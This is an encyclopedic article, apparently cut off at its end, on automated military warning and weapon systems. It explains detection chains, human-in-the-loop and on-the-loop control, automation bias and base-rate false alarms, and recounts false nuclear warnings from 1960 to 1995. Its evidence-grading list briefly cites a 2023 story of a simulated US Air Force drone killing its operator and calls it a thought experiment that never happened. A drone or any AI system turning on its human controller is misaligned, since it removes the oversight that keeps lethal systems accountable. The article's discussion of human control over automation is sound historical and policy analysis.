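# Incidents and alleged incidents involving automated military systems

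## How automated warning and weapon systems work, and where they can fail

An automated military system uses programmed or learned rules to detect or classify objects, recommend actions, or carry out attacks, with or without a person approving each step. Armed forces have built such systems since the early Cold War, at first to warn of bombers and missiles, and later to fire guns and interceptors, fly uncrewed aircraft and draw up target lists. Warning computers have falsely reported nuclear attacks. Air defense crews have shot down airliners and allied jets after misreading their consoles or relying on them too much, and targeting software has recommended targets that were later found to be civilian.

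"Automated" covers much more than what is now called artificial intelligence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defense systems, calls a function automated if it follows a fixed sequence of steps, and autonomous if sensor readings determine which of several preset actions comes next. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous. The study includes machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from an engineer, only as a possibility for future systems.

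Most of the fatal cases before the 2010s involved ordinary programmed rules, some of them already old at the time. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an engineering psychologist's account of more than 35 years with the US Army's Patriot missile system, traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. After an accident, an investigator can read a programmed rule and check whether the machine followed it, but a trained network is much harder to read, and its errors depend on how well the training examples matched the battlefield. Manufacturers' descriptions are a poor guide to which kind of system they are selling. Bode and Watts quote a House of Lords report, according to which defense companies play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down before the United Nations.

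### Four kinds of system

Early-warning systems detect missile launches but do not fire weapons themselves. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect objects rising above the horizon. Computers turn these data into a report for commanders on how many missiles are coming, where they came from, and when they will arrive. Commanders may have only minutes to judge whether the report is true.

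The best-known automatic defensive weapons are Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships; Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radars to its missiles; and Patriot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that all three can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a person firing each shot, and that militaries have fielded them for decades. They are automated because attacks can leave little time to respond. A missile that skims the sea at 300 meters a second and comes over a ship's radar horizon 25 kilometers away arrives in under 90 seconds. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons let supervised systems select and attack targets other than people in local defense of manned bases and vehicles, against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers.

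Uncrewed vehicles vary more in how much they do without a human. A pilot on the ground flies the Reaper drone and controls its targeting by hand. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (an armed drone that searches an area and destroys itself in hitting its target), could already find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. A vehicle's autonomy also depends on what its software does if the radio link fails. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators in a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its course and carry on after losing the signal.

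Decision-support systems gather data, such as images, intercepted signals and existing records, and recommend targets or actions. They do not fire weapons, and the decision formally rests with a person. An error can be in a system's database long before anyone aims a weapon. Just Security notes that it is also unclear where such software fits in the Pentagon's categories of autonomy, because those categories center on the weapon itself.

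### One object through the chain

When a radar detects an aircraft flying toward a missile battery, the battery may attack it. *Who Goes There* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment's study of friendly fire for the US Congress, treats such an attack as a series of steps and argues that correct information at any step can prevent a mistaken shot.

Detection is the first step and is almost entirely automated. The radar sends out pulses and registers an echo when the returning signal is strong enough to stand out from the noise. Engineers set this threshold, and a low setting makes birds, weather and electronic interference appear as objects, while a high one makes the radar miss real objects.

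The computer then links successive echoes into a track, the combat system's record of one object, with its number, position, speed and assigned identity. Operators see the track as a symbol on a screen and refer to it by its number. A track can break when two aircraft fly close together, because the radar may no longer separate them. It can also break when an aircraft passes behind a mountain. If a new echo appears on the far side, the computer cannot determine where that aircraft came from. If a track number ends up on a different object, an operator who later looks up that number will get information about the wrong object.

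Classification means deciding whether the object is an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or a missile that homes in on radars. The computer compares the track's speed and path with stored profiles. Operators are supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as a flight plan or a call from a neighboring unit. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Such situations are common in the lower airspace where Patriot operates.

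Identification means determining whose side a detected object is on. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), which dates from the Second World War. An interrogator beside the radar sends a coded radio query toward the object, and a transponder on board sends back a coded answer. In the Mark XII, the American standard when the Office of Technology Assessment wrote, the query went out at 1,030 megahertz and the answer came back at 1,090, frequencies that civilian air traffic control also uses. A military mode added encryption to keep an enemy from posing as a friend or tricking friendly aircraft into revealing their positions. But crews had to handle secret keys that changed often, and some Army air defense units in Europe complained that this burden stifled their training with the equipment.

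A valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because neutral aircraft, allies with incompatible equipment and friendly aircraft with broken transponders also fail to reply. Identifying an enemy therefore requires other evidence. One method measures the slight frequency shifts that spinning engine blades add to a radar echo, but it identifies only the engine, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport can use the same one.

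Many objects remain ambiguous, so the decision to fire depends on the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when to shoot. These rules vary with the consequences of a mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts an aircraft carrier with the layered defense of a large area. In wartime, the carrier's defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly. In a layered defense, crews assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, because another layer can still intercept it if it is not. Crews' recent experience also matters. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

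Before an engagement, the computer checks the track against the zones in which it may engage and, if there are several targets, ranks them by preset criteria. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot then waits for the operator to authorize firing, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the US Army's manual now requires manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, to reduce the risk of friendly fire, while crews typically engage ballistic missiles and radar-homing missiles in automatic mode.

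Engagement is the most reliable step. The interceptor flies toward a predicted meeting point, receives corrections by radio, and finally steers by its own seeker. The operator may still be able to abort it in flight. Modern weapons almost always go where they are aimed, and in the overwhelming majority of friendly-fire cases, someone aimed the weapon at the wrong target. The first shot is often fatal, which leaves no chance to notice the mistake and cease fire in time.

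### In the loop and on the loop

Patriot's two modes correspond to two terms common in the debate on autonomous weapons. A system has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop" if it attacks unless a person stops it. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is any that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including one that an operator supervises and can override. American policy does not require a human in the loop; Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls this a requirement that does not exist, though officials often cite it. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the US government has deliberately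 left open. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how people operate a system, rather than its hardware. Operators can switch the US Army's Patriot air defense system from one mode to the other. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Training and doctrine also matter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show that organizations can use the same kind of technology differently.

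A formal right to approve or veto gives an operator little control without time and independent information. A crew member who has ten seconds and sees only the label the computer has put on a track can accept the label or override it, but has no way to check it. Bode and Watts observe that at machine speed even a required approval becomes a veto with a time limit. They write that real control requires the operator to understand how the system reaches its results and where it is weak, to know enough about the surrounding situation, and to be able to scrutinize the output rather than simply trust it.

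Habit also weakens human oversight. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, describes a medical machine that halted so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that its operators learned to press a key and carry on, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a malfunction was real, they pressed the key again, and patients received overdoses. Psychologists have run experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley concludes from Patriot that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

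Human operators can catch a system's errors. During the Cold War, officers rejected several false warnings of nuclear attack, usually because they could check another sensor or had some other reason for doubt. Removing the automation would not necessarily be safer, however, because human decisions take time, and against a ballistic missile the delay may cause the interceptor to miss.

### Why most alarms can be false even when the detector is good

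Suppose that a detector examines many objects, few of them hostile. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of objects that really are hostile; *s* the share of hostile objects that set off the alarm; and *f* the share of harmless objects that set it off by mistake. Then the chance that a given alarm is true is

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

In a hypothetical case, 10 of 100,000 objects are hostile. A detector catches 99 percent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about ten of every eleven alarms will be wrong, even though most people would consider the detector excellent. Catching every hostile object would barely change that proportion, because the false alarms come from the 99,990 harmless objects.

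Friendly aircraft can greatly outnumber threats in a real war. Brookings reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot batteries might have expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, overwhelmingly on the American side. Applied to these numbers, the invented error rates above would produce about 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. Patriot's actual error rates were different, and a sortie is not the same as a track, so this result only indicates the scale of the problem. A missing IFF reply is also weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when most aircraft are friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment remarks that where the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably a friend. Early warning of nuclear attack is the extreme case. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack against a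 country with such a system, so every alarm so far has been false.

The decision to fire also depends on the consequences of a mistake, which the formula does not include. A 9 percent chance that a missile is about to hit a ship with hundreds of people aboard might justify firing if the object could otherwise only be a flock of birds, but not if it could be an airliner. The base rate, *p*, rises under heavy missile attack, so automatic fire makes more sense then. Patriot crews had prepared for roughly that kind of war in 2003. Crews can also misjudge *p* and read ambiguous data as fitting the attack they already expect, an error that psychologists call scenario fulfillment.

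A second source with independent errors helps most. If two detectors with the invented error rates both sound an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 percent to about 99 percent if their errors are independent, but stays at 9 percent if both rely on the same faulty data. Similarly, an operator who only rereads the computer's label adds no independent evidence, however carefully he or she reads it.

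### Grades of evidence

What anyone can say about a given accident varies a great deal, from thousands of pages of testimony to a rumor. Five grades cover the range:

1. Officially investigated. A government or international body examined recordings, wreckage or witnesses and published findings. This is the best evidence there is, though the investigator is often the service that fired.
2. Officially admitted but unexplained. The responsible military concedes the event and gives no account of the cause that an outsider could check.
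3. Reported from unnamed sources. Journalists describe a system or an attack on the word of people whom readers cannot identify. Such reports gain weight when separate outlets agree, or when the military's denial concedes part of the story.
4. Inferred from technical capability. A weapon could have attacked without an operator, and somebody concludes that it did. The reported attack by a Kargu-2 drone in Libya belongs here.
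5. Never happened. One example is the 2023 story of a US Air Force drone that killed its operator in a simulation, which the officer who told it later described as a thought experiment.

Evidence grades apply to individual claims rather than whole incidents, because an inquiry may establish beyond doubt that a missile struck an airliner while the only evidence of the computer's role is one anonymous interview. A weapon's ability to fire without human approval is especially weak evidence that it did so, since the same weapon can often also run with an operator approving every shot, and the wreckage may look the same either way.

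## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1960 to 1995

Between 1960 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems raised false alarms over the rising moon, a simulated attack, a faulty computer chip, what was probably sunlight reflected off clouds, and a rocket carrying scientific instruments. No country launched a missile in response. People who have studied the alarms disagree about how much this was due to good design, good judgment or luck.

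### Thule, 5 October 1960

In 1960 the United States was bringing into service the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a group of large northern radars that could give about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet attack. On 5 October the radar at Thule, Greenland, falsely indicated a large incoming strike after detecting the moon.

A pulsed radar measures distance by timing the echo. The moon is about 384,000 kilometers away, so its echo takes more than two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to a later pulse, the moon appears to be a much nearer object. This known weakness of pulsed radars probably caused the false warning at Thule.

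There was also a political reason to doubt the alarm. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day visiting the United Nations, as Sweeney (2022) notes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Operators soon understood that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents that includes part of a formerly top-secret history of American warning systems. Neither source reports the length of the alarm, any alert order or the later correction to the radar, so there is little evidence that the incident came close to war.

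### How NORAD judged a warning

By 1979 American warnings went through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup center in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

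Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated this system after the false alarms of June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explain that a real attack should appear on both the satellites and the ground radars, a few minutes apart. Intercontinental missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines could take less.

The satellites were set to miss no launch, so they also detected many harmless sources of heat. When a signal was doubtful, officers at the four posts held a conference call. These calls had three levels. A missile display conference involved the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior commanders, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered precautions to help forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had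 called one as of October 1980.

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Natural phenomena or changes to the sensors prompted these conferences. Duty officers held another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, about two a week, to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data without any outside signal. NORAD officials thought this happened two or three times a year, but they had kept no records of it before June 1980.

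The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists five threat assessment conferences instead of four in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The extra one, on 6 June 1980, is probably a mistake, because a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

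Two of the conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, on the Oregon coast, detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and the computer reported it as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call at 4 a.m. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had indicated, "with high confidence", an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call left Odom wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

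In March 1980, Soviet troops fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The warning system detected the launches correctly but could not yet predict where one of the missiles would land. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### NORAD, 9 November 1979

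On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. Staff had been using simulated attack data to test NORAD's new 427M computer system, and the data had reached the live displays. No satellite or radar had malfunctioned. 427M automatically passed the warning on to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a top-secret memorandum, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and, like the satellites, had detected none. The officers held a threat assessment conference and concluded in less than six minutes that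 the attack was not real.

Other accounts give slightly different times. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the transmission of the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight to assess that no attack was under way. A later posting by the National Security Archive also gives eight minutes, and reports 1,400 missiles on the screens. The times may differ only because Brown measured to the officers' conclusion and the others to NORAD's formal statement.

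Ten fighters took off to defend North America. So did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though neither Carter nor Brown was aboard. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bomber and missile forces "went on full alert", but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had reasons to be reassuring, but his account deserves more weight because he gave it to the president in a secret document within two weeks of the event.

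It is well established that test data caused the false alarm, but not how the data reached the live display. The press, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that somebody had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion, because the simulation was already running as part of a test and then moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's review board spent four months on the question and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, reported that the "precise mode of failure" of the device that generated the test messages could not be replicated, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

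NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system. Its officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had asked for a separate test computer and that their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test center for $16 million.

Before it was ready, Brown told Carter that a repeat was impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March a computer at a new radar site treated one simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. New precautions made both errors easy to spot, and officers recognized them at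 once. A general was now watching each test, and everybody who would receive the 6 March data had known about the test in advance and was on an open telephone line.

The Soviet leadership knew of the November alarm by the time American newspapers reported it. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by reports that nobody had told the president. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, took the letter for the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp answer. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, took the concern more seriously. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them was disturbing. The hard-liners won, and the American reply called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

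A much-repeated story about a 3 a.m. telephone call has been linked to the alarm of November 1979 but may belong to the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles and then called back to say 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other systems showed no attack. Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, blamed exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better because the June alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. in Washington and the screens then showed 200 missiles and later 2,020.

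### NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980

The June alarms began with a message that had nothing to do with an attack. NORAD continuously sent a test message to the other command posts so that they could see that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The error arose as follows:

1. NORAD's main computers analyzed the data from the satellites and radars, found no attack, and passed on a count of zero.
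2. A minicomputer called a multiplexer put the result into a message and sent it to the other posts.
3. An integrated circuit in the multiplexer, a chip worth 46 cents, intermittently replaced zeros with twos. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200. The twos appeared at random, in different parts of the message and at different command posts.
4. Computers at the receiving posts automatically displayed the altered number as a count of incoming missiles.

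In ordinary binary codes the digits 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one wrong bit was enough to turn a line test message into a warning of attack. If the test message had used another format, the same fault would probably have produced a meaningless message.

The error got through because no program compared the multiplexer's outgoing message with the data that had gone in. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff had no display of the messages they were sending to others.

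There was a brief warning of the trouble. Brown described it to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup center in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody ordered an alert, and NORAD began to investigate. Six days later the fault lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has pieced together the timeline on the research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces from the senators' report, Brown's memorandum and NORAD's own chronology:

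| Minutes from first display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | Its staff called NORAD, which saw no launches |
| 2 | | Strategic Air Command sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 4 | Strategic Air Command: clear | Crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
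| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon, soon afterward: 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed | The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference |
| 15 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 24 | | The duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 29 | | NORAD formally stated that there was no attack |
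| 32 | | The conference ended |
| 33 | | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and followed no pattern that an attack would produce. The alarm still went on for half an hour, and the airborne command post took off about 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false. The senators say the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig, writing on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, finds this "way too generous", because if everyone already knew the data were false, the duty officer did not need a procedure that automatically put aircraft in the air. He thinks the officers were following their checklists,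 which had no entry for a display they did not believe.

After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, and the program failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the backup center's showed 2,020. Crews again went to their bombers and started the engines, although everyone involved knew that the system had produced false data three days earlier. NORAD said almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays, but Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false number appeared. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

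Investigators blamed the chip with slightly more confidence than the evidence supported. Outside laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause, and the contractor Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was responsible. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests. Podvig also notes that a chip that inserts twos does not explain displays of 6 or 9,000 missiles. The multiplexer's message certainly contained a wrong digit, and a failing chip is the most likely cause.

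The repairs addressed the whole path of the message, which made them useful whatever had gone wrong inside the multiplexer:

- NORAD changed the line test to an ordinary communications message with no missile count in it.
- New software checked that the outgoing message matched the data that had gone in.
- NORAD's command post got a display of what it was sending and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out.
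- Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Under most conditions the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors first.

The two reports to Congress disagree about the slow federal rules for buying computers. Hart and Goldwater thought the rules guaranteed obsolete equipment and wanted an exemption for the warning system. GAO found no link between the rules and the alarms and saw no need for an exemption. It traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and missing software checks. It attributed the wider troubles of the 427M system to divided management and to an order from the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force to use standard military computers that were too weak for the job. By then the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and it was five years late.

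### Oko, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had only recently begun to rely on satellites for warning. Its Oko ("eye") satellites flew in long, elliptical orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what one of them, Cosmos 1382, would have seen shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983.

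The satellite was near the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometers above northern Europe. It viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle across the edge of the Earth. Soviet designers had chosen this angle to reduce interference from sunlight reflected off the ground and clouds. The long path through the atmosphere would absorb much of that light, so the hot exhaust of a missile would stand out.

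That night, when it was afternoon in Montana, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in the state, pointed at the sun. High clouds over the base would have been above much of the absorbing air. At such a shallow angle, they could also have reflected concentrated sunlight toward the satellite, like mirrors, instead of scattering it in all directions as clouds normally do. A succession of bright clouds would then have looked like a series of launches.

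The alignment can be calculated, but Forden and colleagues call the clouds a "guess" and offer no weather record. As support, they note that the following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic, where it could see the same missile fields from a very different angle. A reflection that blinded one satellite could not then cause a false signal in the other. Programmers also rewrote the software to filter out such signals, according to Russia Matters. Many later accounts present the reflection as an established fact, and The Washington Post attributed this explanation to an investigation, but none of these accounts cites a Soviet report on the alarm.

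Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, the satellite control center south of Moscow, when a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one missile and eventually five, and gave the warning its highest grade of reliability. Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was real and tell the warning system's headquarters, which would report to the general staff. He told headquarters that it was a false alarm.

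Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews for doubting the warning. The best known is that the system reported only five missiles. Soviet officers had learned to expect an American first strike of hundreds, intended to destroy the Soviet ability to retaliate, and Petrov told the Washington Post that people do not start a war with only five. All five also seemed to come from one base. The system had been rushed into service, and Petrov, an engineer, had recently spent weeks removing errors from its main computer. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the high reliability grade also made Petrov suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach it under the conditions of that night.

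The lack of confirmation from other instruments is harder to weigh. Operators could not see a missile through the optical telescope, but visibility was poor. The ground radars showed nothing, but they could only detect missiles that had risen above the horizon, which would have taken many minutes. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* also notes this delay. If Petrov decided in the first few minutes, the lack of a radar detection was almost no evidence of a false alarm, because the radars would have shown nothing in a real attack too. Petrov later put the odds at the time at 50/50, and he could not relax until the expected time of impact had passed.

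Chatham House also writes that Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the alarm. This is hard to reconcile with the cloud explanation, in which the false signal depends on one satellite's position. The readings may not have been independent, or a detail may have been garbled in the retelling.

Popular accounts, in which Petrov alone prevents nuclear war, understate how much information his superiors had. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that launch alerts went automatically to the air defense forces, the general staff and the national leadership. In 2000, Forden and colleagues had written only that this was possible. Officers higher up could have waited for data from the radars. The Soviet leader could have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it possible to transmit a launch order but would not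 have fired anything. According to Podvig, the launch order would have followed only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button", he said, though he credited Petrov with courage for contradicting a system of which the Soviet military was very proud.

Podvig's argument depends on a frightened leadership following its procedures. Relations with the United States were very bad in September 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard that month, and Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of an American first strike since 1981. If Petrov had confirmed the warning, leaders who already expected an attack would have been under pressure to act within minutes, even if the radars would soon have shown that nothing was coming.

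The military at first praised Petrov, then interrogated him and finally reprimanded him for errors in the logbook. He believed that decorating him would have forced the army to blame the scientists who had built the system. The Soviet government kept the alarm secret, and the public first learned of it in the 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, a retired colonel general, mentioned it in a memoir. Petrov gave interviews to the Washington Post in 1999 and to the BBC in 2013, and later became a standard example in arguments for human control. Most of what is known about the minutes of the alarm comes from his recollections many years later, and retellings disagree on whether he reported the alarm to headquarters as false or did not report it at all.

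### The Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets Norway had launched before, and its first stage came from a retired American tactical missile. The rocket climbed steeply and flew north over the sea toward Svalbard, away from Russia.

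The Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, detected the object. The operators thought its track resembled that of a Trident II, a missile carried by American submarines, and reported a possible attack. The radar and the two Russian satellites watching the missile fields in the United States had worked as intended, but the operators had misidentified a real object.

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry had notified neighboring countries, including Russia, in a letter that gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. The letter did not reach the radar operators. Chatham House reports one account in which the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the military and another in which it got lost in the mail. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required notice of ballistic missile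 launches but not of scientific rocket launches.

Russian officers had some reason to worry about a single missile, because one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could send out an electromagnetic pulse and blind the radars before a larger attack. They also considered the possibility of an attack on the Kola Peninsula, the base of Russia's northern missile submarines. In the usual account, aides within minutes brought President Boris Yeltsin the Cheget, the briefcase that Russian leaders use to authorize a nuclear launch, and he activated it for the first time in history. In another version, officials staged the activation the next day to show that the armed forces were ready. The launch and the letter are well documented, but Chatham House found too few official documents to settle which account of the briefcase is correct.

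Even if the account is true, the president's signal from the Cheget only gives permission to launch, and military crews have to carry out the launch, as Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, explained in 2003. Relations were also far better than in 1983, and Russia and the United States had agreed in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other. Communication remained a weakness. The United States and Russia have centers that exchange notices of missile launches, but Chatham House notes that Russia and Norway have no such arrangement.

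### How close the alarms came to war

Officials responsible for the American system thought it had worked. Brown wrote after the 1979 alarm that the design let people override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" in June 1980, arguing that people had corrected the machines' errors. Starting the bombers' engines was a reasonable precaution, because the crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and could not have bombed the Soviet Union without further orders.

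Others were less reassured by these events. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", but did not say how. Brown was more worried in private than in public. After the June alarms, he told Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum that the situation was "very serious" and that the alarms had further weakened confidence in the computers. He also feared that officers might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones.

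According to a National Security Archive summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan objects to judging safety by outcomes alone. He argues that the same false data might have been far more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the sensors would have shown real launches, and the check that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 would have seemed to confirm the false warning. Sagan also faults officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the command system had allowed one small fault to spread.

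This is a strong objection about the danger of such alarms in general, but it does not show that any of these alarms nearly led to war. In 1979 and 1980, American officers had working satellites and radars that showed no attack, and nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president. Petrov had no comparable check in the first minutes, so the outcome in 1983 depended more on his judgment. Even then, several steps remained before a launch.

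If Soviet officers had seen American bombers start their engines during a false alarm, they might have raised their own alert, which American officers would then have seen. When journalists asked the Pentagon about this possibility in 1980, an unnamed defense official could not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

The danger also depends on when a country plans to retaliate. If its leaders wait for nuclear explosions, a false warning cannot by itself cause a launch. If they plan to fire before the enemy's missiles land, they have to rely on their sensors. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, argued that the United States weakened an important safeguard in the late 1970s when it made launching under attack a regular part of its war plans. The Soviet Union took a different approach in the 1980s with Perimeter,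 a semi-automatic system for retaliation. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. A reflection from a cloud could not have met those conditions, but once they were met, very few people would have been in a position to question the system.

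## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus A300 was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. The cruiser's officers believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them. But the ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from takeoff until the first missile hit it.

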